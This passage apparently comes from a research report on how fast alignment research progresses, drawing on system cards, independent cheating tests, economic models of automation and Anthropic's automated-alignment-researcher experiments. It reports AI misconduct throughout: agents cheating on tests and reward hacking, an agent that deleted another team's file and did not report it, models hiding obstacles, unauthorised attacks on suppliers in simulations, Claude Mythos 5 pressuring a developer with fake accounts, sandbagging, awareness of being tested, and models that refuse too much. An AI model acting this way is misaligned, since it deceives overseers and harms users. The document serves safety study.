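Developers test how often their models misbehave and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. These rates fell quickly in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reported that a monitor flagged deception in 2.1 percent of answers from GPT-5's reasoning model, compared with 4.8 percent for its predecessor, o3. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported that both models wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problem about two-thirds less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did.

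More recent results are mixed, and a single rate of "misbehaviour" would hide the differences between tests. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. In September 2026, UK AISI had found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

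Independent tests make it easier to compare companies. Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

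| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. Google's rate fell from 62.8 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8 percent with Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released only six days before Neon, had more than twice Neon's rate, and the models differ in size and purpose, so the whole fall shouldn't be treated as a trend over time. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is so close to zero that this test will soon be unable to measure further improvement.

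A lower cheating rate can also come from a more capable model rather than a better alignment method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model that needs less guidance than earlier ones, uses tools more effectively and checks its work. Such a model can finish more tasks honestly. Suppose a model cheats on half of the tasks it cannot solve and never on the others. If it cannot solve 40 percent of tasks, it cheats on 20 percent. If its successor cannot solve only 10 percent, it cheats on 5 percent, even though it is no more honest. Tests with impossible tasks avoid this problem because greater ability cannot help a model solve them.

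Some models may behave well in tests because they recognise that they are being tested. During a UK AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about why newer models did better. The two explanations are improved training and awareness of being tested. Only improved training would count as progress in alignment, and misbehaviour rates alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

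System cards also don't state how many people worked on alignment training or how much computing they used. Estimating r for this subarea would require that information for several generations of models, and a test that stayed the same. A developer could provide both fairly cheaply by keeping its old models and running each new test on all of them.

### Benchmarks that track general capability

In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues examined to what extent better models alone could explain rising safety scores. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine the results of many language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. Then they calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed the capability score.

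Scores on many of the benchmarks, including popular tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, closely tracked general capability, so a developer could improve them simply by training a larger model. Scores on other benchmarks, such as those for bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), did not rise with capability. On tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models tended to look more dangerous.

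A safety benchmark whose scores correlate closely with capability can still be useful. People who ask a chatbot medical questions, for example, benefit from truthful answers whatever the reason for them. But the whole improvement in scores cannot be credited to alignment researchers. Suppose a model scores 20 points higher than its predecessor, and models with a similar rise in capability usually gain 15 points. Only the remaining 5 points are evidence that a new alignment method worked. If the field had doubled its effort in the meantime, the gain per doubling would be 5 points instead of 20.

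UK AISI has since made a similar comparison for safeguards, using models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). More capable systems can even be easier to attack, for example if the attacker and the model can communicate in a code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

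Jailbreak resistance is therefore one of the better candidates for measuring returns to alignment research. Improvements are unlikely to come from general capability, so developers have to work on jailbreak resistance specifically. However, the comparison covers models only up to 2025, and newer models may be better at recognising attacks without special training.

Cheating can distort capability scores as well. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets some answers by cheating, its capability score is too high, and adjusting safety results for that score will understate how much alignment researchers contributed to a real improvement. If scores on the safety benchmark get worse as capability rises, the adjustment will overstate their contribution instead.

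### Subareas without a usable series

Researchers have run scalable oversight experiments on debate and weak-to-strong generalisation, but they have no leaderboard that they have used for years on a fixed task. Such a leaderboard would be difficult to maintain because its organisers would need questions that have known answers but are too hard for the supervising human or model, and they would have to replace the questions whenever the supervisors improved.

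Research on evaluations is difficult to measure for a different reason: its output is itself a set of measurements. The number of benchmarks or tested models can grow without the results becoming more trustworthy. A better measure would be how often evaluators catch faults planted on purpose. UK AISI has tried this with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. On small models, classifiers that read the network's internal activity worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read only the model's outputs and written reasoning got worse as tasks became harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model that used external tools.

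A score that combined these results would make evaluators appear to be getting worse, although they were applying their methods to a harder problem. Control researchers face the same difficulty with their monitors. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A research team could improve its monitor every year and still catch the same or a smaller share of bad actions. Measuring the team's progress would require testing the old monitor on the new models as well.

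Work on model organisms and agent foundations has no comparable scores either. Among the six broad subareas, only adversarial robustness has both a multi-year series of results and a rough count of effort. Safeguards have a few good measurements of results but no figures for effort, and alignment training has many results that are hard to compare. The robustness estimate of about 0.2 to 0.4 should therefore not be used as an estimate for alignment as a whole. It comes from a task in which researchers can score any new idea automatically within hours, which they can't do in much of the field.

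## Economic models of what automation does to research

People did most of the research discussed so far, so it cannot show how returns will change once AI systems do much of the work. Several economists have tried to work this out with the Jones law, in which A grows at the proportional rate θ A^(−β) I^λ. Most of their models are about research that makes AI more capable, but much of the reasoning also applies to alignment.

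### Speeding up, raising or shifting the curve

The three possible effects of automation each change a different part of the law.

- Automation speeds up the curve if it increases I, as AI agents do when they add to the research effort.
- It raises the curve if it increases θ, for example because better tools let researchers learn more from every experiment.
- It shifts the curve if it changes λ or β, or removes a ceiling. An AI system that kept track of what every team was doing could reduce duplicated work, which would increase λ.

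Speeding up and raising can be impossible to tell apart from the results alone. Multiplying I by m has the same effect on progress as multiplying θ by m^λ, because (mI)^λ equals m^λ I^λ. At λ = 0.75, ten times the effort increases the pace of research 5.6-fold, and so do tools that increase θ 5.6-fold.

The difference matters a lot for hiring. Suppose a field's AI agents do nine times as much work as its people, and the work is of the same kind. One more person then adds only 56 percent as much as they would without the agents, because the field is more crowded. If the field instead has tools that increase θ 5.6-fold and no agents, one more person adds 5.6 times as much as they would without the tools. A laboratory could test which case applies by giving several teams the same AI systems and computing budget but different numbers of people.

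Neither change affects the returns parameter r. If β is 1.5, r is 0.5, and doubling effort again eventually multiplies A by 1.41, with or without the agents and tools. If AI halved β to 0.75, r would rise to 1 and the same doubling would multiply A by 2. Anyone who expects automation to end diminishing returns is therefore predicting that r will rise.

Some evidence suggests an earlier shift, when image-recognition researchers adopted deep learning. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) used data on models published between 2012 and 2021 to estimate an exponent of 0.15 to 0.18 for computing power and 0.28 to 0.30 for the skill of the research team. With these exponents, a research group that spends efficiently should put about a third of its money into computing. In most fields of US science and engineering, equipment accounts for only 3 to 20 percent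 of research spending.

A larger exponent on computing matters because a field can buy more computers much faster than it can train more scientists. In Besiroglu and colleagues' model of the US economy, widespread use of deep learning in research would permanently raise productivity growth to between 1.7 and 2 times its historical rate. The estimates come from only two image-recognition tasks, and the measure of skill is based on how well a team's record predicts citations. But AI agents could cause a larger shift of the same kind, since they let laboratories turn computing power directly into research labour.

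### Work that AI cannot do

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and AI learns to do 80 percent of the work 100 times faster. The automated part shrinks from eight weeks to about half a day, but the other two weeks remain, so the project runs about 4.8 times faster. Even if the automated part took no time, the gain could not exceed fivefold. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. A hundredfold gain would require AI to take over at least 99 percent of the work.

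This arithmetic assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Researchers can often make up for a shortage of one kind of work by doing more of another, for example by running 50 rough experiments because nobody has time to choose the best five. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes this in a model of AI research. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another, and it is zero if the proportions are fixed. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, L human researchers can never achieve more than the equivalent of

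L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

researchers, however cheap the AI labour becomes. With 80 percent of tasks automated, the limit is a fivefold gain at σ = 0, which matches Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.61, the main value in Tadepalli's calculations, it is about 62-fold. That value comes from a model of automation in the whole economy, and the calculations allow for anything from 0 to 0.83, so the limit for any real field is very uncertain.

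Substitution is probably harder in alignment than in most AI research. Researchers who want a model to score higher can replace good judgement with many trials, because the score shows which trials worked. But more trials of the same kind may give them no evidence about whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. If AI never became reliable at 30 percent of alignment work, the gain could not exceed 22-fold at σ = 0.61, or 3.3-fold at σ = 0.

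Progress can also stall when AI helps with only one part of a system. Cunningham and colleagues describe two processes that together make up a system's compute use. If both use the same amount at first and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the total falls by only about half. They call the result a growth spurt, a period of fast progress that ends when the unimproved part uses most of the compute. Progress is similarly limited when little room for improvement remains. A program that already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can improve only twofold. In alignment, an automated search that already finds 80 percent of a model's faults can increase the number it finds by at most a quarter.

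### Computing power

Researchers need computing power for experiments, and AI agents need it just to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether labour can replace computing in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

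One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6 percent more computing per employee. If this estimate is right, labour and computing are strong substitutes, and a laboratory with many AI researchers could make up for scarce computing by designing its experiments more carefully.

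Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its newest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more experiments. The results differ because each unit of computing became cheaper relative to wages, while these experiments became more expensive as the models grew.

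The next table shows how much total research effort would rise if only labour increased. It assumes that staff initially account for a third of the research budget, roughly the share that Cunningham and colleagues cite for training frontier models. It leaves out any loss from crowding.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times the effort | 1.0 times the effort |
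| 1 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 2.58 | 3.2 times | 20 times |

The data are too weak to choose between these rows. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and final training runs only 10 percent. If the true ratio changed over time, the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong. A different way of calculating computing prices reduced the other estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. The image-recognition study assumed an elasticity of 1 and found that its data supported this.

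Nobody has estimated this elasticity for alignment, but some subareas clearly depend more on frontier-scale experiments than others. Agent foundations research needs almost no compute. Researchers working on safeguards and evaluations need access to the newest models, but mostly to run them, which takes far less compute than training them. Interpretability researchers can do much of their work on small open models, although they have to repeat important results on large ones, as they did with sparse autoencoders.

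Alignment training is probably the most exposed. Developers can test a small adjustment to a finished model with fairly little compute, but testing a method that changes the model's original training data may require a full training run. Scalable oversight is somewhere in between. Researchers can use two small models to imitate the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model, but they cannot be sure the results will hold when people supervise a model more capable than themselves.

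Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers could learn as much from an experiment at a thousandth of frontier scale, the same amount of computing would allow 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Learning from small experiments may be harder in alignment than in capability research, because some problems, such as models recognising when they are being tested, may hardly appear in small models. A reliable method of extrapolation could relieve the computing bottleneck for many teams at once.

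Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to get better data. A laboratory could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. A harder option is to assign staff and computing to teams at random. Alignment teams could do either, and the results would help to distinguish the effects of crowding from those of a shortage of computing.

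### A surge of AI researchers

AI companies can add researchers much faster than any field has before, by running more copies of a model. How much this speeds up research depends heavily on λ. Ten times as much parallel effort makes research about 5.6 times as fast at λ = 0.75, a common assumption for the whole economy, but only 2.5 times as fast at λ = 0.39, the estimate for chess software.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calculates how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. It uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, based on Bloom and colleagues' work on the US economy. US research effort has grown by about 4 percent a year, which in its model supports annual productivity growth of 1.25 percent.

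To make progress ten times faster immediately, effort must jump 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40 percent a year to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find. That is a further 29-fold increase over the decade, which brings effort to about 620 times its original level. If λ were 0.39 and r stayed the same, the initial jump would be 366-fold and the total increase more than 10,000-fold.

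MacAskill and Moorhouse think even these larger numbers are achievable. In their conservative scenario, AI first matches the research effort of all human scientists, then grows fivefold every year for a decade. In their model, this ten-million-fold increase produces more than 300 years of progress.

They acknowledge that some experiments have to follow one another, so a huge workforce might soon run out of work to do in parallel. To allow for this, they tried a version in which the pace of progress grows with the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only 13 times faster, even if ideas never get harder to find. With a λ of 0.75, the same increase would make progress almost 180,000 times faster before ideas got harder to find. Both formulas initially give the same response to a small increase in effort, so present data could hardly distinguish them.

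Automated researchers may have a higher λ than human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2024 study that attributes about half of the apparent crowding among human researchers to falling average ability as a field recruits more people. Copies of a model all have the same ability, so adding more doesn't lower the average. But they may all produce the same ideas, which would increase duplication and reduce λ.

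Making researchers faster would help more than adding researchers. If every step of research ran ten times faster, including the experiments, a field would do ten years of work in one, whatever the value of λ. However, an agent that thinks ten times faster still has to wait for a two-week training run. Computing power can let each agent think for longer or run more agents in parallel, and in a crowded field longer thinking may be better.

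### When better help lowers output

The models so far treat AI labour as reliable. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, consider an assistant that sometimes fails and a user who must decide how much work to do before knowing whether it has failed. They prove that a more capable assistant can reduce total output, even if it doesn't fail more often.

Suppose a researcher has a task with ten equal parts, and doing a part takes effort equivalent to 30 percent of the part's value. The assistant can do some of the parts, but it fails completely one time in five. Repeating one of those parts is useful only when the assistant fails, so the expected benefit is 20 percent of the part's value. This is less than the effort required, so the researcher does only the parts that the assistant cannot do.

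| Parts the assistant can do | Parts the researcher does | Average number finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 |

Output falls as the assistant improves, because the researcher leaves more of the work to it and loses more when it fails. The researcher is still better off, since the effort saved is worth more to them than the lost output, but an employer or a society that depends on the research may not be.

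Greater reliability can also do harm. If the assistant failed two times in five, the researcher would still find it worthwhile to do all ten parts, and would always finish the task. If the assistant could cover all ten parts, reducing its failure rate to one in five would then lower average output from 10 parts to 8.

In the general theorem, the effect of a more capable assistant depends on how the value of extra work declines. Let p(x) be the output from a total input x, and consider −p″(x)/p′(x), the proportional rate at which the marginal return falls. If this rate increases with x, making the assistant more capable at first reduces output and may later increase it. If the rate decreases with x, a more capable assistant always increases output. The rate decreases for logarithms and most common power laws. The risk of reduced output is greater in tasks that have a definite end, after which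 further work adds nothing.

The effect disappears if the user can check the assistant's work perfectly and make up for any failure, but Aouad and colleagues show that imperfect checking does not remove it. Outcome-gradable alignment tasks should therefore be fairly safe from the effect, while fuzzy tasks are exposed to it because researchers may not notice that an argument or an interpretation of an experiment is wrong.

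Reliable help can also reduce output in the long run, if people learn by doing the work themselves. Aouad and colleagues find that this is most likely for advanced or newly learned skills that fade quickly. In a randomised trial they cite, software developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were not significantly faster than those without it, and they scored 17 percent lower on a later test of their understanding. Alignment has many newcomers, and the field will later need some of them to judge the work of AI agents.

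### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Capability research could accelerate on its own, because more capable AI can help build even more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

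Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled every year, which suggests an r of about 1. Doubling research effort then doubles efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points to the index. To sustain the pace of progress, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, which means raising it by about 15 percent per point, before compounding.

The best available estimate of the actual gain is about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI was not clearly making engineers more productive. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain, but also that the gain per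 point is rising, so capability research could pass the threshold soon.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. It depends on a value of r calculated by dividing two growth rates. For chess software, this method gave almost three times the fitted value of r. If r were 0.825, the threshold would be 19 percent, and if r were 1.5, it would be 10 percent, only slightly above the estimate.

Tadepalli argues that a single measure of progress obscures two separate requirements. AI must be able to do a larger share of research tasks, and it must become more efficient so that the same computers can do more work. Without new capabilities, the pace of research is limited by how quickly people can do the remaining tasks. If AI takes on more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, a fixed stock of computers is spread across them and does less of each.

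Each requirement has its own returns parameter, which must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Tadepalli's main estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. In a simulation of 200,000 combinations of plausible values, both were above 1 in 49 percent of cases, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent. The inputs are rough and the model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so the 49 percent is not a forecast.

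The capability estimate uses the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Each doubling of that length removes about 60 percent of the work that only people can do. This assumes that a model can do every task shorter than a certain length, which is doubtful for alignment. A short task can still be fuzzy, such as deciding in an hour whether an experiment really tested for deception.

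Alignment research can benefit from automation without passing any of these thresholds, because the AI systems doing the research improve as other people make AI more capable, whether or not alignment itself progresses. If effective research effort in alignment grew fivefold every year, A would eventually grow by a factor of 5^r a year. This factor is 1.5 at r = 0.25 and 3.8 at r = 0.825, so progress would be rapid even with steeply diminishing returns, as long as effort kept growing at that rate.

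But progress in alignment does not necessarily make the next generation of AI researchers better. If capability and computing power stopped growing, alignment effort would stop growing too, and progress would slow as problems got harder. The main exception is research that makes AI labour more trustworthy. Better scalable oversight, for instance, could let agents take over some fuzzy tasks, which would speed up the rest of the field.

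Alignment might also gain less than capability research from the same AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Capability researchers can use those skills to make training cheaper, even if the resulting models are no better at judging ambiguous evidence. Alignment researchers would then run experiments much faster, but they would not interpret the results any faster.

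## Experiments in which AI agents do alignment research

Economic models of automation need measurements of what AI labour achieves. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents worked on alignment problems largely on their own. Both used outcome-gradable tasks, in which a program scores every result, so the agents could quickly tell whether an idea had worked.

### Agents and people on the same tasks

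In the first experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on weak-to-strong generalisation, which means training a stronger model with only a weaker model's judgements as guidance. Both were small open models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights. In the main task, the strong model had to learn to pick the better of two chatbot answers.

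The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

- The student is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak model's judgements.
- The teacher is the weak model's own accuracy.
- The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training with the correct answers.

The score is 0.5 if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student reaches 70 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent.

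Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings and code with each other. After a combined 800 hours of work, they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

If the two people worked eight-hour days for a week, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in the second experiment, that time would cost $16,800, close to the agents' bill. For similar amounts of money, the people therefore scored 0.23 and the agents 0.97. This comparison still favors the agents, because the people only tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones. Nobody knows what the people would have scored after 800 hours.

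The second experiment, from August 2026, covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave five agents up to 48 hours on each failure. The agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would remove the failure from a small open model. Each method could use one GPU for about 30 minutes and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

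Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark result did not improve. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

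For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average.

However, the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents learned from every score. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero, so the human results were easy for the agents to beat. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

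In both experiments, agents sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring, and the researchers excluded the results they caught.

### How far the gains carried over

A method that scores well on one dataset is of little use to a developer if it fails everywhere else. Wen and colleagues therefore applied two of the agents' methods for chat to mathematics and programming, where the strong model had to judge whether an answer was correct. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives the scores.

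| Task | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Programming | 0.47 | worse than no improvement |

Even the 0.47 was twice the human baseline. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. They suspect their way of reading the model's preferences was too simple. They tried only one method, so this is weak evidence that the agents' work cannot help with larger models. It does show that a method can score near 1 on small models and have almost no measurable benefit for a product.

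The August methods generalized better. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied their selected methods to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original (4.5 times for deception), and the gains remained. They also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another scores the conversation. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

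These gains depended on using several benchmarks. When a team of agents optimised for a single test of prompt injection, which is the insertion of hostile instructions into data that a model reads, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that test. The method closed 2 percent of the gap on one similar test and widened the gap by 12 percent on another. Three teams that each worked on one jailbreak benchmark had the same problem, and their winning methods brought almost no average improvement on benchmarks they had not seen. Measuring returns on a single benchmark would therefore have overstated them.

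In a more realistic setting, Chen and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set raised the model's score on a Petri audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This result is more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4, but the agent was optimising for the same audit that produced the final score.

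The August results apply only to failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks and audits are stand-ins for behaviour in real use, and that they did not test whether the gains survive further training on other tasks. They also acknowledge that researchers at leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas. Their capability checks were fairly loose. All ten selected methods made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and the checks could not reliably catch drops of that size.

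### Returns to longer searches

The April experiment is a poor test of diminishing returns because its score is capped at 1. As the score rose from 0.23 to 0.97, the unrecovered part of the gap shrank from 0.77 to 0.03, which is 4.7 halvings. At a constant pace, each halving would have taken about 170 hours. The first 170 hours would then have added 0.39 to the score and the last 170 only 0.03, so the curve would have looked almost flat at the end even though the agents were still halving the gap at the same pace.

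The agents' methods became more complicated at first, but later the score kept rising while the methods' complexity stayed nearly the same, which also suggests that the easy ideas had not run out. In the August experiment, though, complexity kept rising on every failure.

The August scores stayed further from their ceiling, so they are more informative. On average across the ten failures, the best score reached about 80 percent of its final value in the first quarter of the search. On sycophancy, the final method closed only 26 percent of the gap, so the ceiling cannot explain why progress slowed there.

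Quadrupling the length of the search raised the best score by about 25 percent, or 12 percent per doubling. The number of agents stayed the same, so in the Jones law this corresponds to a depletion exponent β of about 6, similar to the values for corn and soybeans. But progress would also slow if the agents were only guessing. If every method's score were a random draw from the same bell curve centred on zero, the best of 150 draws would be about 24 percent higher than the best of the first 37, even though no idea had become harder to find. The experiment cannot separate this effect from depletion.

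Chen and colleagues also ran two longer searches, in which 12 agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. A score of 20, for example, means that all ten improved by about a fifth of the possible amount.

| Time since the start | Best score, 32-billion-weight model | Best score, 72-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
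| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

The larger model's score rose by about 4.5 points per doubling of time during the first day, then by about 12 points per doubling over the next two days. Returns therefore appeared to be increasing after three days, but the agents then submitted another 112 versions without any improvement.

Part of the slowdown came from a rule against over-refusal. The easiest way to make a model look safer is to make it refuse more requests, so Chen and colleagues rejected any version that refused noticeably more harmless requests. The highest-scoring version of the smaller model reached 48, more than twice the winning version's 21.6, but broke this rule. Over-refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. Returns to safety work look much better if a developer accepts a somewhat less useful model.

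They look worse if progress is measured by audits. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions in the ranking. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Finding a middling method gave almost all of the benefit, and improving from there to the best method added little. Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations. There may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, the small models may be about as safe as brief training can make them, or the returns may be logarithmic. They had only four methods for each failure, too few to tell which explanation is right.

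### Agents with the same ideas

In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues compared two ways of organising nine agents. In one, each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. In the other, the agents chose their own directions and soon concentrated on a few ideas, particularly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

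The agents without directions scored almost three times the human score, or a little under 0.69, while the agents with directions scored 0.97. The agents without directions therefore left more than 0.31 of the gap unrecovered, about ten times the 0.03 left by the other team. Both teams had the same number of agents and the same underlying model, so the difference suggests that the duplication exponent λ depends on how people organise the agents.

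For example, suppose that nine agents pursue only three different ideas, and that several agents working on the same idea achieve no more than one would. The nine agents then make progress three times as fast as a single agent, so λ is 0.5. If each pursued a separate, equally good idea, λ would be 1. These values are only illustrative, because neither Anthropic experiment varied the number of agents while keeping everything else the same.

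The August agents converged even more strongly. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this convergence by giving each agent in a team of five a different idea from a human researcher. They repeated the test seven times and compared these teams with teams that shared one human idea and teams that had none.

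Starting from different ideas made the search more varied at first, equivalent to 3.7 equally popular types of method, compared with 2.8 when starting from a shared idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, all three kinds of team had fallen to the equivalent of about 1.3 types. Their final scores were similar, though the teams without human ideas scored slightly higher. In a larger test across seven failures, 30 searches that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not.

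The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether separate starting points help, possibly because the agents received different kinds of guidance. The April agents received vague directions, while the August agents received detailed proposals that they could abandon after a fair trial. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had found that long lists of specific ideas, written in advance by Claude, led to much worse results than vague directions. A fixed sequence of research steps also did worse than letting the agents decide what to do next.

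Convergence is also less wasteful if the agents improve on each other's work. The August agents could see a shared ranking of methods and copy the code behind the best ones. In a test on sycophancy, removing the shared forum and ranking reduced the share of the gap they closed from 23 percent to 17 percent. Each condition was run only once, and Chen and colleagues warn that repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than six percentage points. If the result holds up, sharing results increased progress even though it made the agents more alike.

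To force the agents to be original, Chen and colleagues ran two extra searches that accepted only proposals an AI judge considered surprising. The winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as those from ordinary searches. In audits, the more original method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Variety may therefore be more useful for occasionally finding a much better method than for raising the average.

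### Stronger baselines and open-ended questions

The Anthropic experiments left plenty of room for easy gains. In April, the human baseline recovered less than a quarter of the gap, and in August, Chen and colleagues deliberately chose models that still performed poorly on the benchmarks. Agents have done much worse when they have had to improve on strong existing methods.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training, starting from an already strong method. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with self-distillation policy optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method.

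GPT-5.6 Sol's method appeared to achieve 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15 percent. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models could use the scores to guide their work, as the Anthropic agents had, so a lack of feedback does not explain the failure. Two newer models had probably seen the paper during training but still failed to match its result, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

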